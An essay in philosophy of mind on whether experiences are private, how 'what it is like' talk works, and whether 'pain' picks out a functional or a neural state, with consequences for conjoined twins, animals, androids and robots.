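Many people would say that we can judge one another's pains only from the outside, as a doctor judges a baby's, because experiences are private. Some philosophers go further and treat privacy as part of what "experience" or "phenomenal" means. If they are right and nothing is private in the relevant sense, these words refer to nothing. If privacy is instead only something people believe about their experiences, they could be wrong about it and still have experiences.

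Someone who calls a toothache private might be making any of three claims:

- Only I can have this toothache.
- Only I can know that I have it.
- Only I can know this without inferring it from something else, such as how I behave.

A dentist who finds an abscess can know that the tooth hurts. So other people may be able to know about a toothache even if they can't have it and can only infer it. In his 1959 lecture *Privacy*, Ayer drew similar distinctions and added that people may call an experience private because its owner has the final say about it.

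### A rule about words or a fact about pains

In §246 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein considers the claim that only I can know whether I am in pain. He says this is false if "know" has its ordinary meaning, because other people very often know when someone is in pain. He also doubts that "I know I am in pain" means anything more than "I am in pain", except perhaps as a joke.

He then compares "Sensations are private" with "One plays patience by oneself" (§248). A game with two players would not be patience, so nobody had to watch card players to discover that it has only one. Wittgenstein thinks that "Sensations are private" likewise teaches how to use the word "sensation" and reports no fact about sensations. People mistake such rules for deep truths because they can't imagine the opposite, as with his example "Every rod has a length" (§251).

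In §253 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein responds to the claim that another person can't have my pains by asking what counts as the same pain. People can tell one chair from two exactly similar chairs because the two stand in different places, but they have no settled practice like this for pains. If "the same pain" means one that is alike in strength, character and location, two people can have the same pain. Conjoined twins might even feel pain in the very same place. Wittgenstein once saw someone strike himself on the chest and insist that nobody else could have *this* pain, and he replies that stressing the word "this" does not settle what counts as the same pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wittgenstein discusses two senses of "private" and thinks that sensations, as people ordinarily talk about them, are private in neither.

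Ayer also thought that whether something is public or private depends on our conventions for what counts as one thing. We say that two observers see one tree, but that two sufferers have two headaches. If this is only a way of counting, we learn little about headaches from it. We also count sneezes by the person who sneezes, so nobody else can have my sneeze, yet a sneeze is a physical event.

But there might also be another way to count experiences. If a headache is an event in a brain, the number of headaches two people have could depend on the number of such events, and then we could find out whether two people ever share one.

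### Joining two brains

Hirstein (2008), in *Mindmelding*, argues that people could share experiences, and that this would remove an obstacle to thinking of experiences as physical. He wants to answer the following argument:

1. No physical states are private.
2. All conscious states are private.
3. Therefore, no conscious states are physical.

Some physicalists, such as the philosopher John Searle, reject the first premise and accept that a few physical states are private. Hirstein rejects the second. He holds that conscious perceptions depend mainly on the temporal and parietal lobes, towards the back of the brain, while the prefrontal lobes contain the "executive" processes that use these perceptions to plan and decide, and that he thinks also produce much of a person's sense of self. Bundles of nerve fibres connect the two regions, so surgeons might one day connect the temporal lobes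 of one person, A, to the prefrontal lobes of another, B. B might then report experiencing A's visual states, and add that what A calls "red" is actually green.

Hirstein stresses that B would be in contact with A's own perceptions, not a copy, whose accuracy people could always doubt. B could not have A's entire conscious state, including the executive processes, because that would amount to being A.

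An example in Dennett (1988), *Quining Qualia*, raises a problem for B's report. Dennett imagines a machine that feeds your visual experience into my brain. With my eyes closed, I correctly describe what you are looking at, except that I say the sky is yellow and the grass is red. A technician then turns the cable's plug upside down, and I say the sky is blue and the grass is green. Dennett asks which way the plug should go. We could decide only by making our reports match, but people with inverted experiences would also give matching reports. Hirstein's surgeons would connect each fibre to its nearest counterpart in the other brain, which is less arbitrary than choosing a position for a plug. Even so, B would compare A's red with reds B remembers, and the result would depend on how the surgeons had joined the two brains.

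### Krista and Tatiana Hogan

Nobody has performed Hirstein's operation, but one pair of twins may have a natural version of it. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in 2006, are conjoined at the head, and a thin band of tissue links their brains. It runs between their thalami, structures deep in the brain that pass on signals from most of the senses. Cochrane (2020), in *A case of shared consciousness*, collects what newspapers and television documentaries have reported about them:

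- With her own eyes covered, Tatiana can report what both of Krista's eyes are seeing. Krista can report what one of Tatiana's eyes is seeing.
- Each can tell when and where someone touches the other.
- Tatiana likes ketchup, but Krista dislikes it and tries to stop her eating it.
- When Tatiana seemed to get a headache, Krista said "my sister has a headache", and then both howled at the same moment. Tatiana later said that both of them get the headache.
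- When Tatiana landed on her buttock while sledging, both cried. Krista said later that she had felt it but it hadn't hurt her.

This evidence is suggestive but weak. Documentary makers choose the most striking incidents, and Cochrane found no peer-reviewed, first-hand report on the twins. Mind Hacks' *best of both worlds* (2010) notes that parents often describe special abilities in their children that disappear when psychologists test them. When the twins were four, a post on the Oxford University Press blog, *Mindmelding: two brains, one consciousness?*, reported that controlled studies were under way, but years later *Shared consciousness and asymmetry* found none.

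Even perfect evidence about what the twins can report would leave their experiences open to interpretation. Cochrane describes three possibilities: the twins might share one consciousness, have two that partly overlap, or have two that are entirely separate. He thinks a single consciousness is unlikely, because each twin seems able to do some things that the other can't, but he says their behaviour and reports fit either of the other two. If signals from Krista's hand go to both brains and each brain produces its own sensation, the twins have two similar experiences. The blog post suggests that their vision works this way, because the signal seems to divide early.

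Cochrane nevertheless concludes that the twins probably share some experiences. He argues that particular parts of the brain produce particular contents of experience, so one piece of brain activity could contribute to both twins' experience. A critic may object that the rest of a person's experience affects how each part feels. Cochrane replies with the example of a musical chord. If one twin heard a D with an F sharp and the other heard it with an F natural, their overall experiences would differ, but they could still share the D. This reply works for a note that people can pick out within a chord, but less well for Krista's report about the sledging accident, because a sensation that doesn't hurt may not be the same sensation as one that does.

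### What such a case could refute

Suppose scientists find that both twins' headaches depend on a single brain process. Someone who counts experiences by brain processes should conclude that the twins have one headache, and that the claim "only I can have my headache" is false. Someone who counts experiences by persons can describe the case as two headaches that depend on one brain process. No discovery could refute this second person, just as no discovery could show that two people were playing patience together, because patience is by definition a game for one.

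The redescription creates a problem for anyone who uses privacy to argue against physicalism. If experiences can't be shared only because of how we count them, then sneezes, which are physical, are private too, and the premise that no physical states are private is false. If the claim that experiences can't be shared is instead meant as a fact about experiences, the twins might be a counterexample.

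Ordinary cases are enough to refute the claim that only I can know about my pain. Parents often know that a child is in pain, as Wittgenstein pointed out. A defender could reply that parents don't really know, because they could be mistaken, but this changes the meaning of "know". By that standard, people would know very little about anything outside their own minds.

The twins' case most directly threatens the claim that only I can know about my experience without inference. *Shared consciousness and asymmetry* explains that a belief has immediate justification if its support does not come from support for another belief. When someone strokes Krista's cheek, Tatiana doesn't seem to infer from Krista's behaviour that Krista feels it. The paper nevertheless argues that, even given the twins' case, people know their own minds differently from how they know other minds.

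There is a good reason to agree. If Tatiana feels a touch, she can know immediately that she feels it. To know that Krista feels it too, she seems to need to know also that they share sensations, or at least that a touch in that place is a touch on Krista. She may have learned this so thoroughly that she no longer thinks about it, but her belief about Krista would still depend on it.

The paper also suggests that the usual contrast between immediate and inferred knowledge is too simple. Some philosophers think that when you see your mother's red cheeks and clenched fists, you can see that she is angry without inferring it. Even then, you know it by perceiving her, whereas she knows it by being angry. The twins may be an exception to many rules about access to other minds, but this difference in the source of knowledge could still hold for them.

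If the twins do share headaches, two people could attend to one pain at the same time and name it. Inward pointing therefore requires only that the speaker is having the experience, not that only the speaker could have it.

### "What it is like"

Niikawa noted that even illusionists can accept that a state is phenomenal if there is something it is like to be in it, as long as the phrase contains no hidden theory. Lewis wrote in 1995 that philosophers who use "what it's like" as a term for qualia use it "in a special technical sense". Alex Byrne also doubts that the phrase has a special use outside philosophy for describing subjectivity.

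Farrell (2016), in *'What it is Like' Talk is not Technical Talk*, argues that philosophers use the phrase "what it is like" in its ordinary sense, not as a technical term. He finds Russell writing in 1926 that "we know what it is like to see a star", decades before Thomas Nagel's 1974 paper "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?", to which many people credit the phrase. He also finds earlier uses outside philosophy. In a 1912 translation of Chekhov's *The Sea-gull*, Nina asks a famous writer: "What is it like to be famous? What sensations does it give you?" None of the philosophers Farrell quotes announces or explains a new meaning for the phrase. Nagel did introduce a technical term, "subjective character", which he explained using the words "what it is like".

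Owesen (2023), in *What-it's-like talk is technical talk*, replies that ordinary speakers may instead want an evaluation, such as "exciting", or a comparison with something familiar. "Knowing what it's like" can also mean being able to imagine and recognise an experience, as in Lewis's reply about Vegemite. In one study, people with no background in philosophy read about a colour-blind Mary who sees red after an operation. Most tended to say that she learns what it is like, and one explained that it is "impossible to imagine a color you have never seen".

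Owesen's main argument is that some philosophers believe the phrase is technical, and that the best explanation for their belief is that it is true. This is not very persuasive, because philosophers also disagree about the meanings of plainly ordinary words such as "know". Some of Owesen's alternative readings also seem strained. An author wrote in 1891 that a man did not know what it is like to be scorched by lightning. Owesen suggests this could mean the man did not know that lightning makes the heart stop, but Farrell's reading is more natural. Owesen is right, however, that people can use the phrase without believing in any special property of experience, just as they can ask what a city is like without a theory of cities.

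The phrase "what it is like" is puzzling even if it is ordinary, because "like" usually means "similar to". When philosophers say there is nothing it is like to be a zombie, they don't mean that nothing resembles a zombie. Lewis also pointed out that being told Vegemite tastes like Marmite doesn't help someone who has tasted neither.

Stoljar (2016), in *The Semantics of 'What it's like' and the Nature of Consciousness*, proposes that "what it's like" sentences are about how events affect people. On his view, "there is something it is like to have a toothache" means roughly that having a toothache affects the person in some way. The person affected need not be the one the event happens to. If Bill goes bungee jumping, we can ask what it is like for Bill or for a friend who gets anxious whenever Bill jumps. The account also covers questions that aren't mainly about experience, such as what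 it will be like for Britain to leave the European Union.

D'Ambrosio and Stoljar, in *Two Notions of Resemblance and the Semantics of 'What it's Like'*, argue that "like" can keep its usual meaning. Alice can resemble a member of the basketball team without resembling any particular member, if she has the features typical of one. Similarly, someone who asks what a toothache is like can be asking for its features, specifically how it affects someone, rather than for something else that it resembles.

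If Stoljar is right, the words "what it is like" do not imply that experiences are private, indescribable or nonphysical. They don't give a functional definition either, though "affects" may sound causal. A toothache affects a person partly by hurting, and functionalists and their opponents disagree about whether hurting is a matter of causes and effects. In *Is there anything it is like to be a bat?* (2002), Peter Hacker goes further and denies that there is anything mysterious here to explain. He thinks the "qualitative character" of an experience is only the character of that particular experience and how the person felt in having it.

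### The coffee tasters

Dennett accepts that people have conscious experiences and that these experiences have properties. He denies that there are qualia, by which philosophers have traditionally meant properties that are:

- **ineffable**: nobody can tell another person exactly what they are;
- **intrinsic**: they don't depend on relations to anything else, and seem simple and unanalysable;
- **private**: nobody can compare them between people;
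- **directly apprehensible**: their owner is aware of them immediately.

He tests this idea with two coffee tasters at Maxwell House, Mr Chase and Mr Sanborn. Both loved the coffee when they started, and neither likes it now. Chase says the coffee tastes the same as it did six years ago, but he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer likes that taste. Sanborn says his standards haven't changed, but the coffee tastes different to him because something has gone wrong with his taste buds or another part of his perceptual system.

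Either man could be wrong. Chase's experience of the coffee might have changed so gradually that he didn't notice, while his standards stayed the same. Sanborn might be misremembering the old taste, as people remember a childhood classroom desk as bigger than it was. Or both the taste and the standards might have changed a little.

Tests could help us judge Chase's claim about how the coffee tasted six years ago. If he can't recognise a coffee he drank a few minutes earlier, we should doubt it. But Dennett thinks tests can't always distinguish a change in taste from a change in how someone reacts to it. He imagines that surgeons cross the connections from Chase's taste buds, so that sugar tastes salty, and that Chase later adapts until he behaves exactly as he did before. Suppose scientists trace the adaptation to the process that compares new tastes with remembered ones. This process might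 have restored the old experience, so that sugar tastes sweet to Chase again. Or sugar might still taste salty to him, but because his memory has changed, he thinks it always did. Dennett argues that we couldn't find out which from either the brain science or Chase's own judgment.

He concludes that people do not apprehend their qualia directly, since Chase may need outside experts to find out whether his have changed. The example also counts against the idea that the taste is intrinsic. When Chase tells his wife that he dislikes the same old taste, she says that his dislike changes the experience. If she is right, the taste can't be separated from his reaction to it.

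The example shows that people can be wrong about how their experiences have changed. It is weaker evidence against the claim that Chase knows how the coffee tastes now. Dennett replies that if nothing follows from this supposed knowledge, there is little point in claiming it. But something could follow from it, since Chase can compare two sips within a few seconds and say whether they taste alike. Chalmers can also accept the example, because the beliefs he calls incorrigible concern only present experiences.

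Dennett also argues that because nobody could tell whether Chase's experience has changed, there is no such property. This step relies on something close to verificationism, as did the disputed step in the argument about the private diary.

### Losing a belief or losing the referent

Even if Dennett is right that no property of experience is ineffable, intrinsic, private and directly apprehensible, people may still have phenomenal properties. The word "atom" comes from a Greek word for something uncuttable, but when physicists split atoms, they concluded that people had been wrong about atoms, not that atoms didn't exist. Biologists did conclude that there was no *élan vital*, the special force that living things were supposed to have. They could have kept the term as a name for DNA, but Dennett says this would have been foolish, and he thinks the same about keeping "qualia".

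Dennett therefore needs the four properties to be close to the meaning of "qualia". Some philosophers define qualia more mildly, as just the phenomenal features that make experiences resemble and differ from one another. Dennett replies that "phenomenal" is no clearer than "qualia". He can notice by introspection that some visual experiences make him think about going to bed, but it isn't obvious whether this counts as a phenomenal feature. Frankish's illusionism likewise depends on a strong meaning for "phenomenal", though not for "pain".

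Defenders of inward pointing should treat most of the four properties as beliefs about experience rather than parts of its definition. If a speaker names whatever feeling they are attending to, the name can still refer to that feeling even if it turns out to be shareable or describable by science. Direct apprehension is harder to treat this way because, on Chalmers's account, people who weren't acquainted with their experiences would have no pure phenomenal concepts. Even so, acquaintance need not be part of a definition of "pain".

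Physicalists such as Papineau and Balog also need to treat the privacy and ineffability of experience as things people believe about it, rather than as part of its definition, because they want phenomenal concepts to refer to brain states or functional states. They can allow that people know about these states in a special way. A follower of Wittgenstein can accept that "sensations are private" is true by definition, but only as a rule for using words, which implies nothing about hidden objects.

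Analytic functionalists can put some of these ideas into a definition. Lewis could count "people usually know when they are in pain" among the platitudes about pain, and a functional state could fit it. But a state cannot be what it is because of its causal role and also have a nature independent of all its relations. In his 1995 paper, Lewis found a similar conflict in the idea that a person who has an experience knows exactly what its quality is. He thought this idea was part of the ordinary concept of qualia and that materialists had to reject it. Strictly speaking, then, a materialist should say that nothing deserves the name "qualia". But Lewis thought speakers had never settled how strict to be, and that states which fit the rest of the concept might deserve the name well enough.

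## What inward pointing picks out, and what follows for functionalism and machines

Defenders of inward pointing say that a speaker gives "pain" its meaning by attending to a pain. But people can interpret any act of pointing in several ways. In §28 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines someone who defines "two" by pointing at two nuts. The learner may think that "two" is a name for this group of nuts. Brown and Papineau, in *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism*, call this the qua problem, after the Latin for "as". Someone who points at a shoe might mean it as a shoe or as a piece of leather. Brown and Papineau conclude that a speaker needs some idea of what kind of thing they are pointing at.

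The patient who names the buzzing in her heel has such an idea, because she means a sensation, so "S" isn't a word for her heel or for a nerve in it. But while she attends to the buzzing, she is in a state that feels a certain way, a state with certain causes and effects, and a neural state. Many physicalists think that the felt state is one of the other two, and calling it a sensation doesn't settle which. This makes no difference while people use "S" only of each other, but it matters when someone asks whether an octopus or a robot could feel the same buzzing, since either might have a state with the same causes and effects but no neural state like hers.

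In *Hard, Harder, Hardest*, Balog separates a question about knowledge from a question about reference. Block's "Harder Problem" is whether we could ever know that a creature physically unlike us is conscious. Balog's "Hardest Problem" is to explain how, if physicalism is true, phenomenal concepts could refer to definite properties that other minds can also have.

### Nine candidates for pain

Pruss (2024), in *Physicalism and "pain"*, lists nine physical properties that he plausibly has when, and only when, he is in pain. Eight combine a neural state, N, or a functional state, F, with a type of brain. The ninth requires only a central control system in state F. The table groups the properties by which creatures could feel pain if "pain" named that property. "Yes" means that the creature could feel pain, but it would still have to be in state N or F.

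| What "pain" might name | Chimpanzee | Cat | Octopus | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human brain in state N or F | No | No | No | No |
| A primate brain in state N or F | Yes | No | No | No |
| A mammalian brain in state N or F | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Any brain in state N or F | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Any central control system in state F | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All nine properties have the same causal relations to the rest of what goes on in him. So if he defines "pain" by pointing at the state he is in, he has pointed at all of them. Pruss turns this into an argument against physicalism:

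1. If "pain" refers to a physical property, people can settle whether a suitably programmed computer could be in pain by deciding how to use the word.
2. They can't settle it that way.
3. Therefore, "pain" doesn't refer to a physical property.

People who point at water face a similar choice. In *Does illusionism kill sentientism?*, the blogger jackmastermind imagines someone pointing at a golden chalice full of H2O and saying "that's water". The word might stand for that substance, for any clear, runny liquid, or for whatever is in the chalice. To find out which, we can ask the speaker what makes the liquid water. If they would reject Kripke's "fool's water", which looks like water but is a different substance, they mean the substance, and chemists know what sort of thing to look for.

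The only answer we can get from introspection about what makes a state pain is that it feels bad. Kripke would accept this answer, but a scientist can't tell from it whether to look for a kind of neural activity or a causal role. Everyone who has reported a pain so far has had both.

What a speaker notices about a thing doesn't settle which of its properties a word names. As jackmastermind points out, someone looking at a cup of water notices that it is transparent and runny, not that it is a particular compound, but can still be using "water" to name the compound. Likewise, people notice that they want a pain to stop and don't notice any neurons, but this doesn't settle whether "pain" names the functional state or the neural one.

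### Whether nature selects the referent

If speakers' use of a word fits several properties equally well, the word may refer to the most natural one, meaning the one that best matches the real divisions in the world. Philosophers call this idea reference magnetism. In *Human and Animal Minds*, a review of a book by Carruthers, Simon suggests that it could apply to phenomenal concepts. A person's pointing would then have a definite target even if nothing in their mind selected it, and even if we didn't know which property it was.

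Pruss doubts that this works for pain. He thinks the last of his nine properties, a central control system in state F, is probably the simplest, but that it is not decisively more natural than the others. Similarly, he thinks biologists had to decide whether "fish" would cover whales and dolphins, even though one choice may have been slightly more natural.

Nicholas Shea proposes, more specifically, that a concept refers to whatever explains the success of the inferences people make with it. Birch (2022), in *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*, tests this with the phrase "that sort of neighbourhood". Suppose a speaker uses it for places that are wealthy and have few guns, and correctly infers that litter there will soon disappear. If the residents' wealth explains why the inference succeeds, and the scarcity of guns doesn't, the phrase refers to wealthy neighbourhoods on Shea's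 proposal.

People also make successful inferences about experience. For example, someone who consciously sees a thing is likely to remember seeing it, and someone who has never experienced colour will struggle to imagine it. But Birch argues that these inferences don't favour F over N, because N is the mechanism that performs the function F in humans. A psychologist can explain the link between experience and memory by how F connects with other functions, and a neuroscientist can explain it by how N connects with other mechanisms. Both explanations are good, and they don't compete. To separate the two properties, we would need successful inferences about the experiences of creatures that have F without N, such as insects or robots. But we can't count such an inference as successful without assuming that these creatures have experiences.

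So naturalness might exclude some odd candidates. Birch thinks Shea's proposal may also help decide how detailed a description of the function should be. It helps much less when one candidate is a function and the other is the mechanism that performs it.

### Whether a speaker's judgments draw the boundary

Philosophers who treat phenomenal concepts as recognitional might say that "pain" covers whatever the speaker would recognise as pain. Carruthers develops a similar idea in *5. The Positive Semantic Argument* on The Brains Blog. In his example, a visitor to a city says "This is the sort of neighborhood where we should live!" but can't say what sort it is. Carruthers suggests that another neighbourhood is of the same sort if someone with the visitor's dispositions to judge would judge it to be of that sort on seeing it.

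Carruthers then asks whether a monkey has states of "this sort", where the speaker uses the phrase while attending to an experience. By the same test, it does if the speaker's dispositions to judge, placed in the monkey's mind, would lead to the judgment that it contains such a state. But having those dispositions requires being able to think about one's own mental states, and a monkey that could do this would no longer have the mind that the question was about. Carruthers concludes that the test gives no answer, and that there is no fact of the matter about whether the monkey has such states.

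Simon explains the difficulty with a goldfish. If the goldfish had enough of a human mind to make the judgment, it would judge correctly that some of its states are "like this". The test would therefore count the actual goldfish as conscious, whatever its actual mind is like, which makes the test far too easy to pass. There would also be several equally good ways to give a goldfish such a mind, and one of its states might count as conscious under some but not others.

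The test works for neighbourhoods because the visitor can go to a new neighbourhood without changing it. It doesn't work for minds very different from ours. That gives us reason to doubt that speakers' judgments set the boundary of "pain", but not yet to think that there is no boundary.

### Whether the concept reveals the quality

Chalmers's pure concept R presents phenomenal redness as the quality it is. If people have such concepts, the concepts alone determine what they refer to. Birch says that dualists avoid the problem in roughly this way. They accept the intuitive picture of experience as intrinsic and not functional, and they believe that a property fitting this picture exists.

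But dualists have to explain why we should believe this property exists, how it fits into a scientific view of the world, and how anyone could find out which other creatures have it. Even if the concept R referred to exactly one quality, we might still be unable to discover whether a robot ever experiences it. Revelation would therefore settle Balog's question about reference without making Block's question about knowledge any easier.

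Physicalists who rely on phenomenal concepts can't easily use this answer. They think much of the intuitive picture is wrong, and Birch argues that too little of it remains to decide between F and N. They also can't leave the choice to experts the way Burge's patient leaves the meaning of "arthritis" to doctors, because textbooks on consciousness refer readers back to their own experiences.

### Whether anything settles it

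In *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, Papineau concludes that nothing settles whether "pain" refers to N or F. He compares it with a traditional Arctic word for whale oil. Its speakers later acquired a petroleum product that looked and worked like whale oil. The word applied to the new product if it stood for anything with that appearance and use, but not if it stood for a biological or chemical type. Speakers had never needed to choose between these meanings, so their earlier usage probably hadn't settled the question. On his view, "pain" is unsettled in a different way from "bald", which is vague because it lacks a sharp cut-off on a single scale.

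On Papineau's view, the candidates also differ in whether they include a person's history. Some philosophers identify experiences with representations, and hold that a state represents water, for example, only if it has had the right connections with water. Papineau imagines someone who came together by chance in a swamp and is exactly like you inside. The swamp person would describe their experiences just as you do, so we couldn't learn from their words whether history matters.

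Most people will object that whether a robot is in pain isn't a matter of how to use a word. Papineau replies that they are tacitly thinking of pain as something over and above neurons and functions. Someone who knew everything about the new oil's chemistry, origin and uses, but still wondered whether it was *really* whale oil, would be making the same mistake. A physicalist can use this reply to answer the second premise of Pruss's argument. Someone who finds that premise obvious will think the reply explains away a fact about pain, so the comparison with whale oil is unlikely to persuade anyone who isn't already a physicalist.

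Papineau holds that the robot's own experience is definite. "The doppelganger definitely feels as it does, however that is," he writes, and only whether our word "pain" applies to that feeling is indefinite. This is plausible for "pain", but he says the same about "conscious", which is harder to accept. If the robot definitely feels some way, then it feels something, and people who ask whether it is conscious want to know whether it feels anything. Papineau would have to say that "feels as it does" means only that the robot has some mode of being, which he thinks plants and stones have too.

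### Commander Data

In *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, Block (2002) assumes there is a fact about such cases and argues that we have no idea how to discover it. His example is Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*. Block stipulates that Data's states have all the causal relations that common sense recognises in ours, but that his brain has a fundamentally different physical basis, perhaps silicon chips.

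Data's similarity to us gives us a reason to think he is conscious, but Block thinks further discoveries could cancel that reason. Suppose the state that plays the role of pain in Data were one that, in humans, regulates the pituitary gland without producing any experience. We would then have less reason to think Data's state hurts, even though its role would be the same. Block therefore stipulates that nothing in Data's brain is like this or otherwise counts against his being conscious.

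Block argues that similar effects can have different causes, so feelings could cause our behaviour without causing Data's. He gives the example of two computers that perform the same computations, one using electricity and the other using fluid in pipes. The fluid produces the hydraulic computer's results, but the electronic computer produces the same results without fluid.

Block also thinks that a different physical basis alone doesn't justify believing that Data feels nothing. So we have no adequate ground for a belief either way, and no idea what would count as one. The science of consciousness begins with human beings and creatures with similar brains. To extend it to creatures like Data, scientists would have to include some of them among their examples, which would require already knowing which ones were conscious. Block allows that people may one day find a way around this problem.

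The problem arises only for people who reject functional definitions. If a functional definition of "pain" is correct and Data meets it, then he is in pain, and no discovery about silicon could count against this. Block says his opponents may treat the problem as a reason to reject his kind of realism about experience.

Papineau and Block agree about what evidence we could get, so no experiment on Data would decide between them. They disagree about whether "conscious" already has a definite referent. Block therefore needs something, such as reference magnetism, to give it one. If physicalism is true and none of the proposed ways of choosing between F and N works, Papineau's conclusion, though it sounds odd, is better supported.

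### Which kinds of functionalism survive

If inward pointing gives "pain" its meaning, analytic functionalism is false, for the following reason:

1. Speakers tie "pain" to a feeling by attending to it, and no causal role is part of the word's meaning.
2. So someone could understand the word, accept that pains exist, and deny without contradiction that they have any of their usual causes and effects.
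3. If analytic functionalism were true, this denial would be a contradiction.
4. Therefore, analytic functionalism is false.

None of these steps concerns the nature of the feeling, so pain could still turn out to be a functional state, as water turned out to be H2O. Block therefore treats functionalism based on scientific psychology as compatible with his realism about experience, and opposes only functionalism based on analysing concepts.

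The first step is stronger than many defenders of inward pointing need. They can allow that the patient with the buzzing heel relies on a general idea of sensation, which may include something about what sensations do. Inward pointing would then refute the claim that a causal role is the whole definition, but a causal role could still be part of it.

Analytic functionalists can't claim that a definition makes the reference of "pain" perfectly definite either. Lewis and other functionalists disagree about whether the word names the state that plays the role or the property of being in such a state. Birch notes that people would have to choose between these readings when deciding how to treat other creatures.

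Kammerer (2024), in *Sentientism Still Under Threat*, doubts that everyday beliefs about consciousness could single out one property. Many people find it obvious that Block's population of China, linked by radio to carry out the functions of a brain, would feel nothing as a whole, which favours a neural property. Many also find it obvious that a person would stay conscious if silicon chips with the same functions gradually replaced their neurons, which favours a functional one. A definition that included both beliefs would be inconsistent, and philosophers disagree about which to give up.

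It wouldn't help to add to the definition that consciousness is always definitely present or absent. Kammerer imagines someone who regularly meets the twins Elias and Ernest but believes they are one man called Bob. This person is sure that Bob is always either definitely in a given place or definitely not, but "Bob" still doesn't refer to one twin rather than the other.

### What a silicon duplicate could show

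Empirical functionalists need evidence that pain is a functional state. Papineau describes how scientists could look for this evidence, starting from people's reports. If some brain activity is absent during certain pains, it can't be pain. If it occurs when people feel heat but deny feeling pain, it isn't enough for pain. Such research has found, surprisingly, that people report no experience of some of the visual processing that guides their hands. Scientists could reject many functional theories in this way and gain some confidence in one that survived.

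A theory can also gain support from what it explains. In Block's example, identifying freezing with the formation of a lattice of H2O molecules explains why ice floats, because the lattice is open and less dense than liquid water. A functional theory of pain would gain support if it explained why pain is so distracting, or why morphine can leave a patient feeling a pain that no longer bothers them. But a theory about the neurons that perform these functions could explain the same facts, so this evidence supports empirical functionalism only against theories that explain less.

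Papineau imagines scientists finding that men's and women's brains use somewhat different neural arrangements to carry out the same computations for pain. He argues that this wouldn't be evidence for functionalism, because women could no longer assume that men meant the same thing by "pain". But people have always counted both sexes among their examples of people in pain, so they would surely respond to the discovery by saying that pain doesn't depend on those neural details. Existing usage therefore probably rules out some very narrow neural candidates for what "pain" refers to, but we can't infer anything from it about silicon.

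Testing a silicon duplicate that has F but not N wouldn't show us whether pain is F or N. If the duplicate felt pain when pricked with a pin, pain wouldn't be N, and if it felt nothing, pain wouldn't be F. But it would say "I am in pain" in either case, because F includes whatever leads people to say so. If pain is F, the report is true, whereas if pain is N, the duplicate's word "pain" stands for something else. We would therefore have to know already whether pain is F or N to interpret the report. Papineau adds that using a human subject would make no difference, since a patient whose damaged pain mechanisms had been replaced with silicon would give the same report for the same reason.

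Building the duplicate would still test whether a silicon device can do everything that the neurons do. If none can, functionalists and identity theorists would have no silicon duplicate to disagree about. If the engineers succeeded, they would show that F can exist without N, but not that F is pain. Functionalists need F to be possible without N if their theory is to imply that machines can feel pain.

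Some functionalists argue that people must be pointing at a functional state, since they would still judge that they were in pain if their neurons were gradually replaced. According to jackmastermind, this begs the question. If someone replaced your brain with a typewriter that printed "I am in pain, and it's awful!", there would still be a "judgment" of a sort. A functionalist will say that the typewriter lacks the right organisation, but the argument was supposed to show that organisation is what matters.

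The reply succeeds against an argument that relies only on the final report. Gradual replacement is harder to dismiss, because the person would notice no change at any stage. Someone who thinks pain is N has to accept that a person could lose all feeling while sincerely insisting that everything felt the same. This counts seriously against the view, but it isn't a contradiction, because noticing a change would itself depend on the chips.

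### Animals

Nobody has built a silicon duplicate, but many animals may have something like F without N. Birch describes a study by Robyn Crook, who injected acetic acid into pygmy octopuses. They groomed the injured spot until she gave them a local anaesthetic. Later they preferred the chamber where they had received the anaesthetic and avoided the one where they had been injured. In mammals, conscious experience seems to depend closely on the neocortex, which octopuses don't have. An octopus may well be conscious if "conscious" names a functional property, but it is not conscious if the word names the neural mechanism found in mammals.

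Carruthers thinks there is nothing to find out in such cases. In *Why the Question of Animal Consciousness Might Not Matter Very Much* (2005), he wrote that if a state is conscious only because its owner can have thoughts about it, many animals are unlikely to have phenomenally conscious experiences. He later adopted global workspace theory, according to which a perception is conscious when the brain makes it widely available to the systems that reason, remember and report. He states his new view of animals in *4. The Negative Semantic Argument* (2020), on The Brains Blog.

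Carruthers holds that an experience is either phenomenally conscious or not. Even a drowsy patient who hears only a mumble of voices is definitely having an experience. He says the workspace theory fits this in humans, because information either reaches the workspace or doesn't. But other animals have systems that are only partly like ours, and nothing in our use of phenomenal concepts fixes how close the resemblance has to be, so we could only stipulate a boundary. He accepts that the same is true of human infants and some people with brain damage. He says this doesn't matter "in the slightest", because someone who knew exactly how a monkey's mind worked would know everything there was to know about it.

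In *Global workspace theory and animal consciousness*, Birch accuses Carruthers of a double standard for holding that no future science could overturn the intuition that consciousness has no degrees, while giving up the intuition that there is a fact about whether animals are conscious. Birch also thinks Carruthers dismisses too early the possibility that consciousness depends on a core broadcasting mechanism that some animals definitely have. In *The global workspace theory, the phenomenal concept strategy*, Black objects that Carruthers's reasoning would also imply that there are no facts about human consciousness.

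The charge of a double standard seems fair, because a physicalist who lets science correct the intuitive picture of experience has no obvious reason to protect one part of it. If consciousness can have borderline cases, an animal that closely resembles us may still be clearly conscious even if a shrimp is a borderline case. Brown and Papineau make a similar point about cats. The concept of consciousness might clearly apply to anything with a cat's sensitivity and control over its actions, and then cats would be conscious however people refined the concept in other ways.

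Birch nevertheless thinks the choice between F and N leaves the moral status of many animals unsettled. Most people would give more weight to the interests of a conscious animal than to those of a similar animal without experiences. If there is no fact about whether birds and octopuses are conscious, there is none about whether they deserve this extra weight. People could decide to favour animals with mammalian brains, but Birch imagines a species of bird that evolves a human capacity for reflection. These birds form their own concept of consciousness by attending to their own states, and nothing settles whether it refers to F or to the neural mechanism found in birds. By the same reasoning, they could decide to favour animals with brains like theirs and treat human beings as unconscious. Birch doesn't think this counts against physicalism, since an unwelcome view may still be true.

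### Robots and language models

jackmastermind draws a similar conclusion about a robot. Sentientism is the view that a being matters morally because it can have good and bad experiences, such as pleasure and pain. Suppose that engineers build a robot with your functional organisation and somebody "tortures" it. If you defined "pain" by pointing at your own states, and your pointing was unsettled between a functional and a physical state, then there is no fact about whether the robot is in pain. According to sentientism, there is then no fact about whether the torture is bad. jackmastermind thinks that at least one of the following must be true:

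- Sentientism is false.
- Illusionism is false.
- People cannot define "pain" by pointing.

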